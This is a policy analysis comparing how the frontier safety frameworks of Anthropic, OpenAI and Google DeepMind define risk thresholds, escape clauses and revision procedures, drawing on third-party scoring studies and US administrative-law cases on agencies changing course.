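To judge the consequence of crossing a threshold, the assessor asks whether a reader could predict, before the model exists, what the company would have to do. OpenAI's High threshold is predictable on theft and much less so on misuse. To protect a High model from theft, OpenAI lists practices that it "will require", including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock on-call security staff and independent audits. An auditor could check whether each is in place. For misuse, OpenAI offers only illustrative examples in an appendix. Its rule for Critical models clearly requires it to halt development, but OpenAI also writes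 the standard for ending the halt, and it can do so after the halt has begun.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, insiders decide what unclear words in their frameworks mean. This hardly matters for a deadline given in months, which leaves little to interpret, but it matters a lot for words like "significantly".

### The threshold for helping novices make weapons

Chemical and biological weapons make a good test case because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover them, and because the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds look almost identical at first. Both concern models that help people with basic technical training, but the clauses differ when compared side by side.

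| Clause | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| What they can then do | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
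| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses |
| What the company does about misuse | Keeps its safeguards at least as strong as they are now | Requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| What it does about theft | Keeps up its existing security controls | Requires a list of security practices |

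A model might be able to help a chemistry graduate make a toxic agent but give no useful help with spreading it. That model would meet OpenAI's wording but might not meet Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying the agent.

The frameworks also differ in the scale of harm they cover. An attack that killed 3,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic sets no figure, and its examples of catastrophic harm are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A strict reader could argue that 3,000 deaths fall short of that. Anthropic may well read its threshold less strictly, but the wording would allow the strict reading.

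OpenAI's 2021 baseline is a strength because, without a fixed date, a company could compare each new model with the previous one and find every time that it adds only a little. Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold, though for its threshold on novel weapons it suggests using what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

Neither company says how many people a model would have to help to meet its threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly" leaves the number open too. A more exact threshold might specify a trial comparing people with and without the model, and state how large a difference in their success would count. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons,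 so outsiders may not find separate chemical results.

OpenAI's other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, repeats the novice threshold as "Tier 2" and makes it easier to check. It gives examples of the help that would count, such as advice that is similar to talking to an expert, hard for a non-specialist to find online, and accurate enough to fix problems. An outside biologist could judge whether a model's answers fit that description. The document is vaguer about what OpenAI must do once a model reaches the threshold. It calls for "appropriate" mitigations and bars release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for those levels. Critics of a release should therefore read both documents, because this one describes the threshold better but the other is firmer about safeguards.

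OpenAI has also shown that a company can apply a vague trigger cautiously. *ChatGPT agent*, the safety documentation for a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, reports that the company treated the product as High in biology. OpenAI did so without "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but version 2 would also have allowed it to wait for better evidence, and still allows it to do so in future cases.

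On misuse, OpenAI bars a release until the safeguards are sufficient, while Anthropic promises a minimum level of protection. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it already uses. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content) "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Researchers could test against that benchmark by attacking the old and new systems in the same way and comparing the results. However, Anthropic does not say in that entry that it will hold back a model if the protections fail. OpenAI has the clearer rule on release but no public benchmark for the safeguards. It commits to choosing an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and its promise would be much easier to check if it published those thresholds at each launch.

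Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI safety organisation SaferAI, found that an earlier version linked these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. An outsider would find that harder to apply than OpenAI's figures for deaths and losses. For misuse, Google DeepMind described measures that it "may include", which belongs in the lowest grade.

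Google DeepMind was more definite about theft. It tied its capability levels to a scale from the research institute RAND that grades security by the strength of the attackers it should stop. OpenAI listed many security practices but did not say how strong an attacker they must stop. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 75% and OpenAI 10% on this criterion. Even so, Google DeepMind described stronger security at one level only as "recommended".

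Version 3.1 tightened parts of this. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, the company now commits to "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The update also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger "proportionate" assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a Critical level, though the company still decides how much is proportionate. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described early safeguards as part of its normal development work, and the new levels set a trigger for some of it.

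### What Anthropic plans and what it only recommends

In version 3.4, the gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry varies by threshold. The gap is small for the novice threshold, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but will not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

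The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is much wider for novel weapons. This threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that developers show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or get round its safeguards. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and share advice with policymakers. It does not say in that entry that it expects to meet its recommendation.

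The recommendations describe what "a frontier developer" should do. The word "should" can sound like a duty, but it would be a misreading to accuse Anthropic of breaking a recommendation or to cite one as a promise. Some recommendations do become commitments for the most capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong safety measures.

Anthropic separates the two because it worries about stopping work while less careful rivals continue, though it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The separation leaves readers to judge Anthropic's conduct by its own plans.

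Even the plans need careful reading. Anthropic introduces them as things it "expects" to achieve regardless of what other companies do. In a footnote, it calls them commitments but adds that the column only summarises other parts of the policy and related documents. One of those documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will grade its own progress.

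So a "will" in the table may be weaker than it looks. For example, Anthropic writes that for models that could automate AI research, it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical development work and AI systems that search them for problems. This reads like the kind of goal found in the Roadmap, and if it is, Anthropic could miss it without breaking the policy.

Anthropic firmly promises to report on the goals. It will maintain a Roadmap, publish it with redactions, keep old versions available, and say whether it has met its goals. It must also discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports. But it will only "strive" not to lower a goal simply because it could not reach it. An assessor should therefore grade each goal as "attempted" and the reporting as "firm". Anthropic would keep its policy if it missed a security goal and said so, but would break it if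 it dropped the goal and never mentioned it. Anyone could show the breach by comparing the old and new Roadmaps, unless the goal was redacted.

Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push people inside the company to do work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. This is a reasonable use of nonbinding goals, but it works only if someone outside the company reads the results and the company cares when they are poor.

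### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues read twelve frameworks this way, applying 65 weighted criteria to each and publishing a score, supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process, with these four areas weighted equally. Scores range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

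Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so the scores should not be read as exam marks. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The 54% figure is more informative because every provision behind it already appears in at least one company's framework. This weakens the excuse that nobody could write a firmer framework, though it does not show that a single company could carry out all the provisions at once.

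All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest risk they are willing to accept. A full definition would combine the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI gives figures for severity but not for probability, which is why "sufficiently minimize" is so hard to interpret. If OpenAI named the greatest yearly chance of severe harm it would accept from a release, critics could dispute its estimate of that chance for a particular model. At present they cannot tell what estimate would be too high.

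Measurable targets for misuse safeguards were just as scarce. No company scored above 10% for these, and none specified anything like a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Yet ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The companies have explained how they make release decisions better than they have explained how safe a model must be.

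The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are out of date because both companies have replaced the texts that the researchers scored. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. That version earned full marks for setting intervals between evaluations in terms of both time and computing power, while version 3.4 sets a timetable for Risk Reports instead. OpenAI's 33% is for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it plans to revise. The study is still useful for its method and as a record of 2025.

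Scoring also requires judgement in choosing the weights and reading ambiguous sentences. Two researchers produced the first scores and two others reviewed them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this, and concerned readers can check the published reasons for the scores.

Other rating schemes give different results because they consider different evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. The AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch and the Index both consider evidence such as safety research and the documents companies publish with their models. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks,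 and Meta's was more explicit than Google DeepMind's about threats and monitoring.

The main objection to SaferAI's approach is that it rewards companies for what they write without checking what they do. A careless company might do well if its document is skillfully drafted, while a short document would earn even a careful company a bad score. The researchers accept this and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also could not judge whether thresholds were set at suitable levels, so a company could earn credit for a threshold so high that a model would already be dangerous before reaching it.

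This is a good reason not to use the scores to rank the companies by safety. It is a weaker objection to judging the frameworks by them, because outsiders are supposed to be able to learn from a framework what to expect before a dangerous model exists, and they cannot learn that from good habits that are unwritten.

### When loose wording is defensible

Some of the companies' loose wording is excusable because nobody yet knows the best way to test these models or make them safe. Anthropic once specified that testers should use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and it required a sixfold safety buffer. It replaced both with more general requirements in 2024, partly because specific methods can become outdated. A company that had to follow an old test might miss a danger that a better one would find. Stelling and colleagues also accept that discretion may be practical while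 technical uncertainty is so high.

Good reasons for flexibility about methods do not justify leaving the aim undefined. A company can decide later which classifier to use and still say now how often attackers may get past it. If it cannot defend a number, it can name an existing system as the minimum, as Anthropic has done. It can also explain afterwards what a vague word meant in a particular case. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major launches, with some redactions. If it did this consistently, readers could compare its decisions to learn what it means by "meaningful" help, and they would notice if the meaning changed.

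Some details should stay private, because the exact settings of a system that detects weapons requests could help someone evade it. Independent reviewers could see those details and publish their conclusions. For this reason, SaferAI gives credit for outside checks on some criteria, even where the public commitment is weak.

Vagueness is hardest to defend when it makes a breach impossible to show. An assessor can test for this by trying to describe, for each commitment, an event that would break it and the evidence outsiders would have. If Anthropic went seven months without publishing a Risk Report, outsiders would know. If OpenAI rated a model High and released it with no safeguards against misuse, outsiders should be able to tell from its launch documents, because OpenAI promises to describe the safeguards for such models. If Anthropic switched to weaker classifiers, outside researchers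 might be able to prove it if they had good records of how well the original ones worked.

It would be much harder to catch OpenAI releasing a High model with poor safeguards. Critics might show that the safeguards were easy to bypass, but OpenAI could reply that its own experts had judged them sufficient, and the critics would have no published figure to check that judgement against. A company that says only that its safeguards "may include" certain measures could also leave out all of them without breaking its word.

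## How firm the rules should be, and when exceptions are justified

Even a precise commitment does little good if the company can drop it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Companies usually reserve some power to do this in an escape clause, which says when they may set a commitment aside. Anthropic's policy has the longest history of such clauses. The company promised in 2023 to pause, with a very narrow exception, later widened the exception, and removed the promise in February 2026.

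### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build capable models faster than it could protect them. If a model set off a warning test for the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, training could resume after Anthropic wrote better tests and updated the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

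Anthropic foresaw a "substantial loosening" of these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The company would act only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and in a footnote Anthropic refused to count rivals' language models as part of the background risk against which it judged its own, because that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

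Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the second version had a broader exception. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

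The new exception relied on marginal risk, the kind of reasoning that the 2023 footnote had rejected. Its trigger was also much more common. Rogue states are rarely on the verge of causing a catastrophe, but when several companies are developing similar models, one of them may often be about to pass a threshold with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments before loosening its rules, and only had to lobby one of them afterwards.

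Readers could easily miss the exception in version 2.2 because it was in a footnote to the rules on amending the policy. The main text still had firm rules. If Anthropic could not protect a model adequately, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and it would not train anything equally capable until its security was good enough. Many people took the promise to be unconditional, and some later complained that Anthropic had let them think so.

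Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited a collective action problem, in which companies could make everyone safer by acting together, but one company acting alone may achieve nothing or make things worse. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Version 3.0 also introduced a procedure for marginal-risk reasoning, which applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust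 have to approve the report only if this reasoning plays a "major role", so Anthropic's managers must first judge how much they relied on it to know whether they need anyone else's approval.

### What remains of the promise

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
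| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace a leading weapons scientist but did not cross that threshold would not trigger either commitment to delay.

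The first two situations also leave a gap between them. Suppose Anthropic has two competitors with equally capable models, one careful and one careless. Anthropic has no lead, so the first commitment does not apply. One competitor has weak safeguards, so the second does not apply either. A promise to pause would be hardest to keep in this situation, and it is also where outsiders would most like to know what Anthropic will do. Anthropic has said only, in April 2026, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover.

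Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because companies know little about each other's safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Doubt about competitors used to be a reason to keep the stronger safeguards, but now it leaves the weaker ones in place.

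### OpenAI's exception for a rival's release

OpenAI added its own exception when it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

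OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's second version was in two ways. It applies when a rival releases a model, which outsiders can check because a release is public, whereas under Anthropic's version they would have to guess whether a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also set a minimum for its own safeguards, which Anthropic did not.

That minimum could be very low, though. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI could stay "more protective" with very little protection of its own. The condition about overall risk is also weak, because once a dangerous model is available, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little, even though the second might be cheaper, easier to use or available to many more people. OpenAI decides how much of an increase is meaningful, just as it decides what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice.

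In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing a new version, so anyone relying on this clause should check whether OpenAI has kept it.

### The case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic and had earlier helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old promise was a mistake and that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would pause regardless of what others did. He makes three main arguments.

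Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, not a warning. Anthropic would then lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models by pausing, without making the world safer. Whether he is right depends on facts that outsiders can dispute, such as how long the pause would last, who would overtake Anthropic, and whether that company is really more careless. Karnofsky declines to name the companies.

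If six companies pose equal risks, each can truthfully say that the other five create most of the danger. If all six relax their safeguards for that reason, the total risk may rise a great deal, even though no single decision seemed to matter much. A marginal-risk analysis should therefore consider what would happen if competitors reasoned the same way. Anthropic's procedure does not explicitly require this.

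Karnofsky also argues that rules written early often turn out to be bad. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what its ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less. The company put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected less glamorous security work as a result.

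The higher levels were a bigger problem because people generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within about two years, and Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that protection in that time without pausing or slowing down drastically. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible".

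This is a good argument against promising specific safeguards years in advance, but a weaker one against promising to keep up safeguards that already work. Anthropic reported that it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so it could have kept a narrower promise that, if those safeguards stop working, it will hold back any model that needs them. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even then.

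### When honest findings are expensive

Karnofsky's third argument is that a rule with severe consequences for a company can distort its judgement about whether the rule has been triggered. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. His admission supports a change he was promoting, but it is also awkward for an Anthropic employee to make.

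An example with invented figures shows how the pressure works. Suppose a pause would cost a company $200 million, while wrongly denying that a model has crossed a threshold would cost it $300 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The company's testers think there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed. Declaring the threshold met costs $200 million for certain, while denying it costs $150 million on average (half of $300 million). A company that cared only about money would deny it unless the chance was above two-thirds.

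Suppose instead that the rule requires $30 million of extra safeguards and public reporting rather than a pause, and that these would also prevent the $300 million loss. Declaring the threshold met is then cheaper whenever the chance exceeds 10%. The company has much less reason to fool itself, but if the safeguards are weak, the public also gains less from an honest finding.

Two other changes could get the same result as softening the rule. If outside auditors and regulators could raise the cost of a wrong denial to $2 billion, the company would do better to declare the threshold met at any chance above 10%, even with the $200 million pause. The company could also make a pause less costly, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023 by planning its finances for one. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest when nobody outside the company can check its findings.

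Another partial remedy is to shift the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model had not. Testers who thought the chance was 50% could not have shown that. Anthropic followed this approach in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. But those safeguards were manageable for Anthropic, so we can't infer how it would have behaved if the same finding had required a pause of a year or more.

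### The case for firm rules

The usual reason for making a firm rule in advance is that people reason badly when they have a lot to lose. A company deciding whether to pause may have a finished product, waiting customers and a rival about to launch. Even honest managers may then find it easy to believe that the risk is small or that the rival is worse. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for such reasoning, but thinks bad commitments can do as much harm.

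Anthropic's experience gives some support to firm rules. Karnofsky believes the old policy led the company to make its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons-related purposes than it otherwise would have. This took good research and also the help of many people who had other priorities. Engineers had to build classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and the cloud companies that offer Claude had to apply the same rules.

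Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, and only partly because a failure might delay a model. If so, Anthropic's new public goals could work almost as well. But the company also faced a possible delay at the time, so its experience cannot show how well the goal would have worked alone. Karnofsky calls this "very much an open question".

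A firm rule also makes a breach easier to see. Under the old policy, critics could have proved a breach by showing that Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke much less reaction than a broken promise would have.

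They add that a pause could have served as a warning to other companies and governments. Many companies say AI is dangerous, but one that gives up revenue because of the danger is more believable, and its example might have led to the joint action that Anthropic wants.

Karnofsky doubts this because of what he calls the "grey zone", a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous either. Nine months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, while laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Karnofsky fears that others would see a pause based on such evidence as a false alarm.

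This is a serious problem for biology, but the evidence is sometimes clearer. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it could cite one model that might have Critical ability in cybersecurity and an actual break-in by another.

OpenAI's decision also bears on Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI stopped some work, but it released the model from the Critical case within a month, and the break-in may have influenced the decision to stop more than the framework did. Anthropic's pause on general releases, reported in November 2026, shows that a company can also stop when no promise requires it. Neither case shows what a company would do if pausing meant falling a year behind.

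### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had for its promise to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. The first was to pause as promised, at the risk of falling behind. The second was to keep the promise but use its exception. The third was to drop the promise openly, explain why, and add other measures to make up for the loss. They prefer the third, because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding very little risk even when that was untrue.

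Even so, their verdict is mixed. They were "rather negative" at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they grew more positive on a closer reading. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports would cover some models that it uses only internally and explain why it was going ahead. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever actually pause. They conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

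They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest some firm promises that would have been little burden, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

Their case for dropping the promise is persuasive about the second option, but the third option has the same problem. Anthropic can still argue that its models add little risk, and it no longer needs an exception to do so. One improvement is that it must now put the argument in writing and, if it relies on it heavily, get approval from the board and the Trust. But Anthropic could have added those requirements to the old exception and kept the promise.

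Karnofsky considered a similar option, preparing the new policy but adopting it only when Anthropic needed the exception. He says this would not "obviously" have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two conflicting plans to work from. He also thought using the exception in the grey zone would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop commitments when these became inconvenient. The first objection is practical and fairly convincing. The second depends on how the company uses the exception, which a well-written clause can control.

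### What an acceptable escape clause would contain

The English rule against fettering requires officials to stay open to exceptions. Applied to AI companies, the rule supports Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception. A company that refused to consider any exception, even when its models were needed to stop a catastrophe, would be following its rule too rigidly.

But the rule against fettering does not allow a public body to ignore its policy. To make an exception, the body has to consider the particular case and give reasons that distinguish it from the cases the policy was written for. By that standard, an AI company could not justify an exception just by saying it has competitors, because Anthropic and OpenAI had competitors when they wrote their frameworks. The company would need to explain why a specific competitor's conduct makes a specific safeguard pointless or harmful for the model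 in question.

When METR introduced safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested wording for an exception, which Karnofsky quotes in his defence of version 3.0. The table compares METR's wording with the companies' clauses on five points that an assessor should check.

| | METR's suggestion | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Others' work creates unacceptable risks and other remedies have failed | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
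| Evidence | The company's belief | A "compelling case" | Not specified | Rigorous confirmation and a risk assessment |
| Decision-maker | Not named | Board, after consulting the Trust and governments | Board, after consulting the Trust | Not named in the clause |
| Notice | Tell staff, the board and governments that the work is no longer safe | Publish the case as far as possible | Publish the change and acknowledge the overall risk | Acknowledge the adjustment publicly |
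| Return to the rule | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The trigger for an exception should be an event that outsiders can confirm, as in OpenAI's clause, and it should be related to the safeguard the company wants to relax. For example, a rival's poor protection against cyberattacks doesn't justify weakening protection against biological weapons. The company should also exclude emergencies it helped to create from the list of valid triggers.

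To justify an exception, the company should write down how much risk it expects to add, the benefits and drawbacks of a pause, and what would happen if its rivals used the same exception. It should not have to prove that a catastrophe is near. METR's wording required a company to declare an immediate catastrophic risk. Karnofsky now thinks that was too strong, because a company that is unsure how serious the risk is could not honestly declare this. Such a company could still say that it can no longer show that the risk is low.

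The people who want to release a model should not be the only ones who approve an exception. Anthropic's requirement that the board and the Trust approve some Risk Reports is a reasonable example, but it would be better if it applied whenever marginal risk contributed to the decision. Management would then have no reason to understate how much it relied on marginal risk.

A company that uses an exception should tell the public before the release, or on the same day at the latest, and should identify the model and the safeguard. If some details would help attackers, the company can withhold them and still disclose that it has used the exception.

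None of the four clauses sets out how the company would return to its rule. A simple solution is an expiry date: a company might relax a safeguard for 90 days, after which the original requirement would apply again unless the same people approved an extension based on new evidence. The exception should also end early if its cause disappears, for instance if the rival adds the missing safeguards or withdraws its model. If the company wants to keep the weaker standard permanently, it should amend the framework and defend the amendment.

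## How frameworks are revised and how revisions should be judged

A company that can rewrite its commitments doesn't need an escape clause. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. Some changes replaced tests that didn't work and others removed promises, often in the same document.

When an agency changes a policy, American courts give it a lot of freedom over what the new policy contains, but they require it to be open about the change and explain it.

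### The legal test for changing course

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, used not to penalize broadcasters for a single swear word blurted out on air. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at the Golden Globe awards, it declared that one use could be indecent. It then found two earlier Fox awards shows indecent. An appeals court set those findings aside, partly because the court's own precedents required a fuller explanation from an agency that reverses a policy.

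In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC by five votes to four. The majority held that an agency changing its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so and must have good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to convince a court that the new policy is better. The agency may have to explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have come to depend on the old policy.

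The FCC acknowledged that its position was new and disavowed its earlier rulings. It fined nobody, including NBC, which had broadcast Bono's remark, because "existing precedent would have permitted this broadcast".

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) failed the test in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012 it had run a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to many young people who had arrived as children and had no legal status. In 2017 it decided to end the programme because the Attorney General considered it unlawful. The Supreme Court set the decision aside, again by five votes to four, because DHS had not considered ending the benefits, such as permission to work, while keeping the protection from deportation. DHS had also ignored the people who had enrolled in degrees, started businesses or bought homes because of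 the programme.

DHS argued that the programme had never conferred any rights. The majority replied that this might weaken the case for reliance, but that DHS had to weigh reliance when it made the decision. The majority also refused to consider new reasons that a later Secretary offered nine months after the decision.

In the most recent of these cases, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with the FDA. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the agency had issued guidance on the evidence it wanted and then rejected their applications by a different standard. The Court applied the usual test, which FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Vape Ban Hits the Right Note* quotes: an agency must give a reasoned explanation, "display awareness" that it is changing position, and consider serious reliance. The justices unanimously found that the FDA had not unlawfully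 changed position. An article in the National Law Review explains that they thought the appeals court had been too eager to treat ambiguous, heavily caveated guidance as a definite position. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) adds that a guess about how strictly an agency will enforce its rules does not count as serious reliance.

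Applied to safety frameworks, *Wages* implies that a company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards can lower them later without changing its stated position, because it never had a definite one. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) objects that when the FDA makes policy this way, people have to piece the rules together from individual decisions. Anyone trying to learn what OpenAI means by "sufficiently" has to do the same with the company's decisions.

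Government agencies can sometimes change their positions with very little procedure. The Department of Labor said in 2006 that typical mortgage loan officers did not qualify for overtime pay, and in 2010 it said the opposite without consulting the public. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the department did not need a consultation to replace an interpretation it had been free to issue without one. Critics of AI companies therefore can't assume that a public body would have had to consult them before amending a similar document. But a court could still have reviewed the department's reasons for the change.

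### Who can amend a framework, and when outsiders find out

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change to the company's safety framework, but can approve it even if the Trust objects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, but doesn't require it to show a draft to anyone outside the company.

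OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The same leaders therefore decide whether to release a model and whether to change the rules for releasing it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year.

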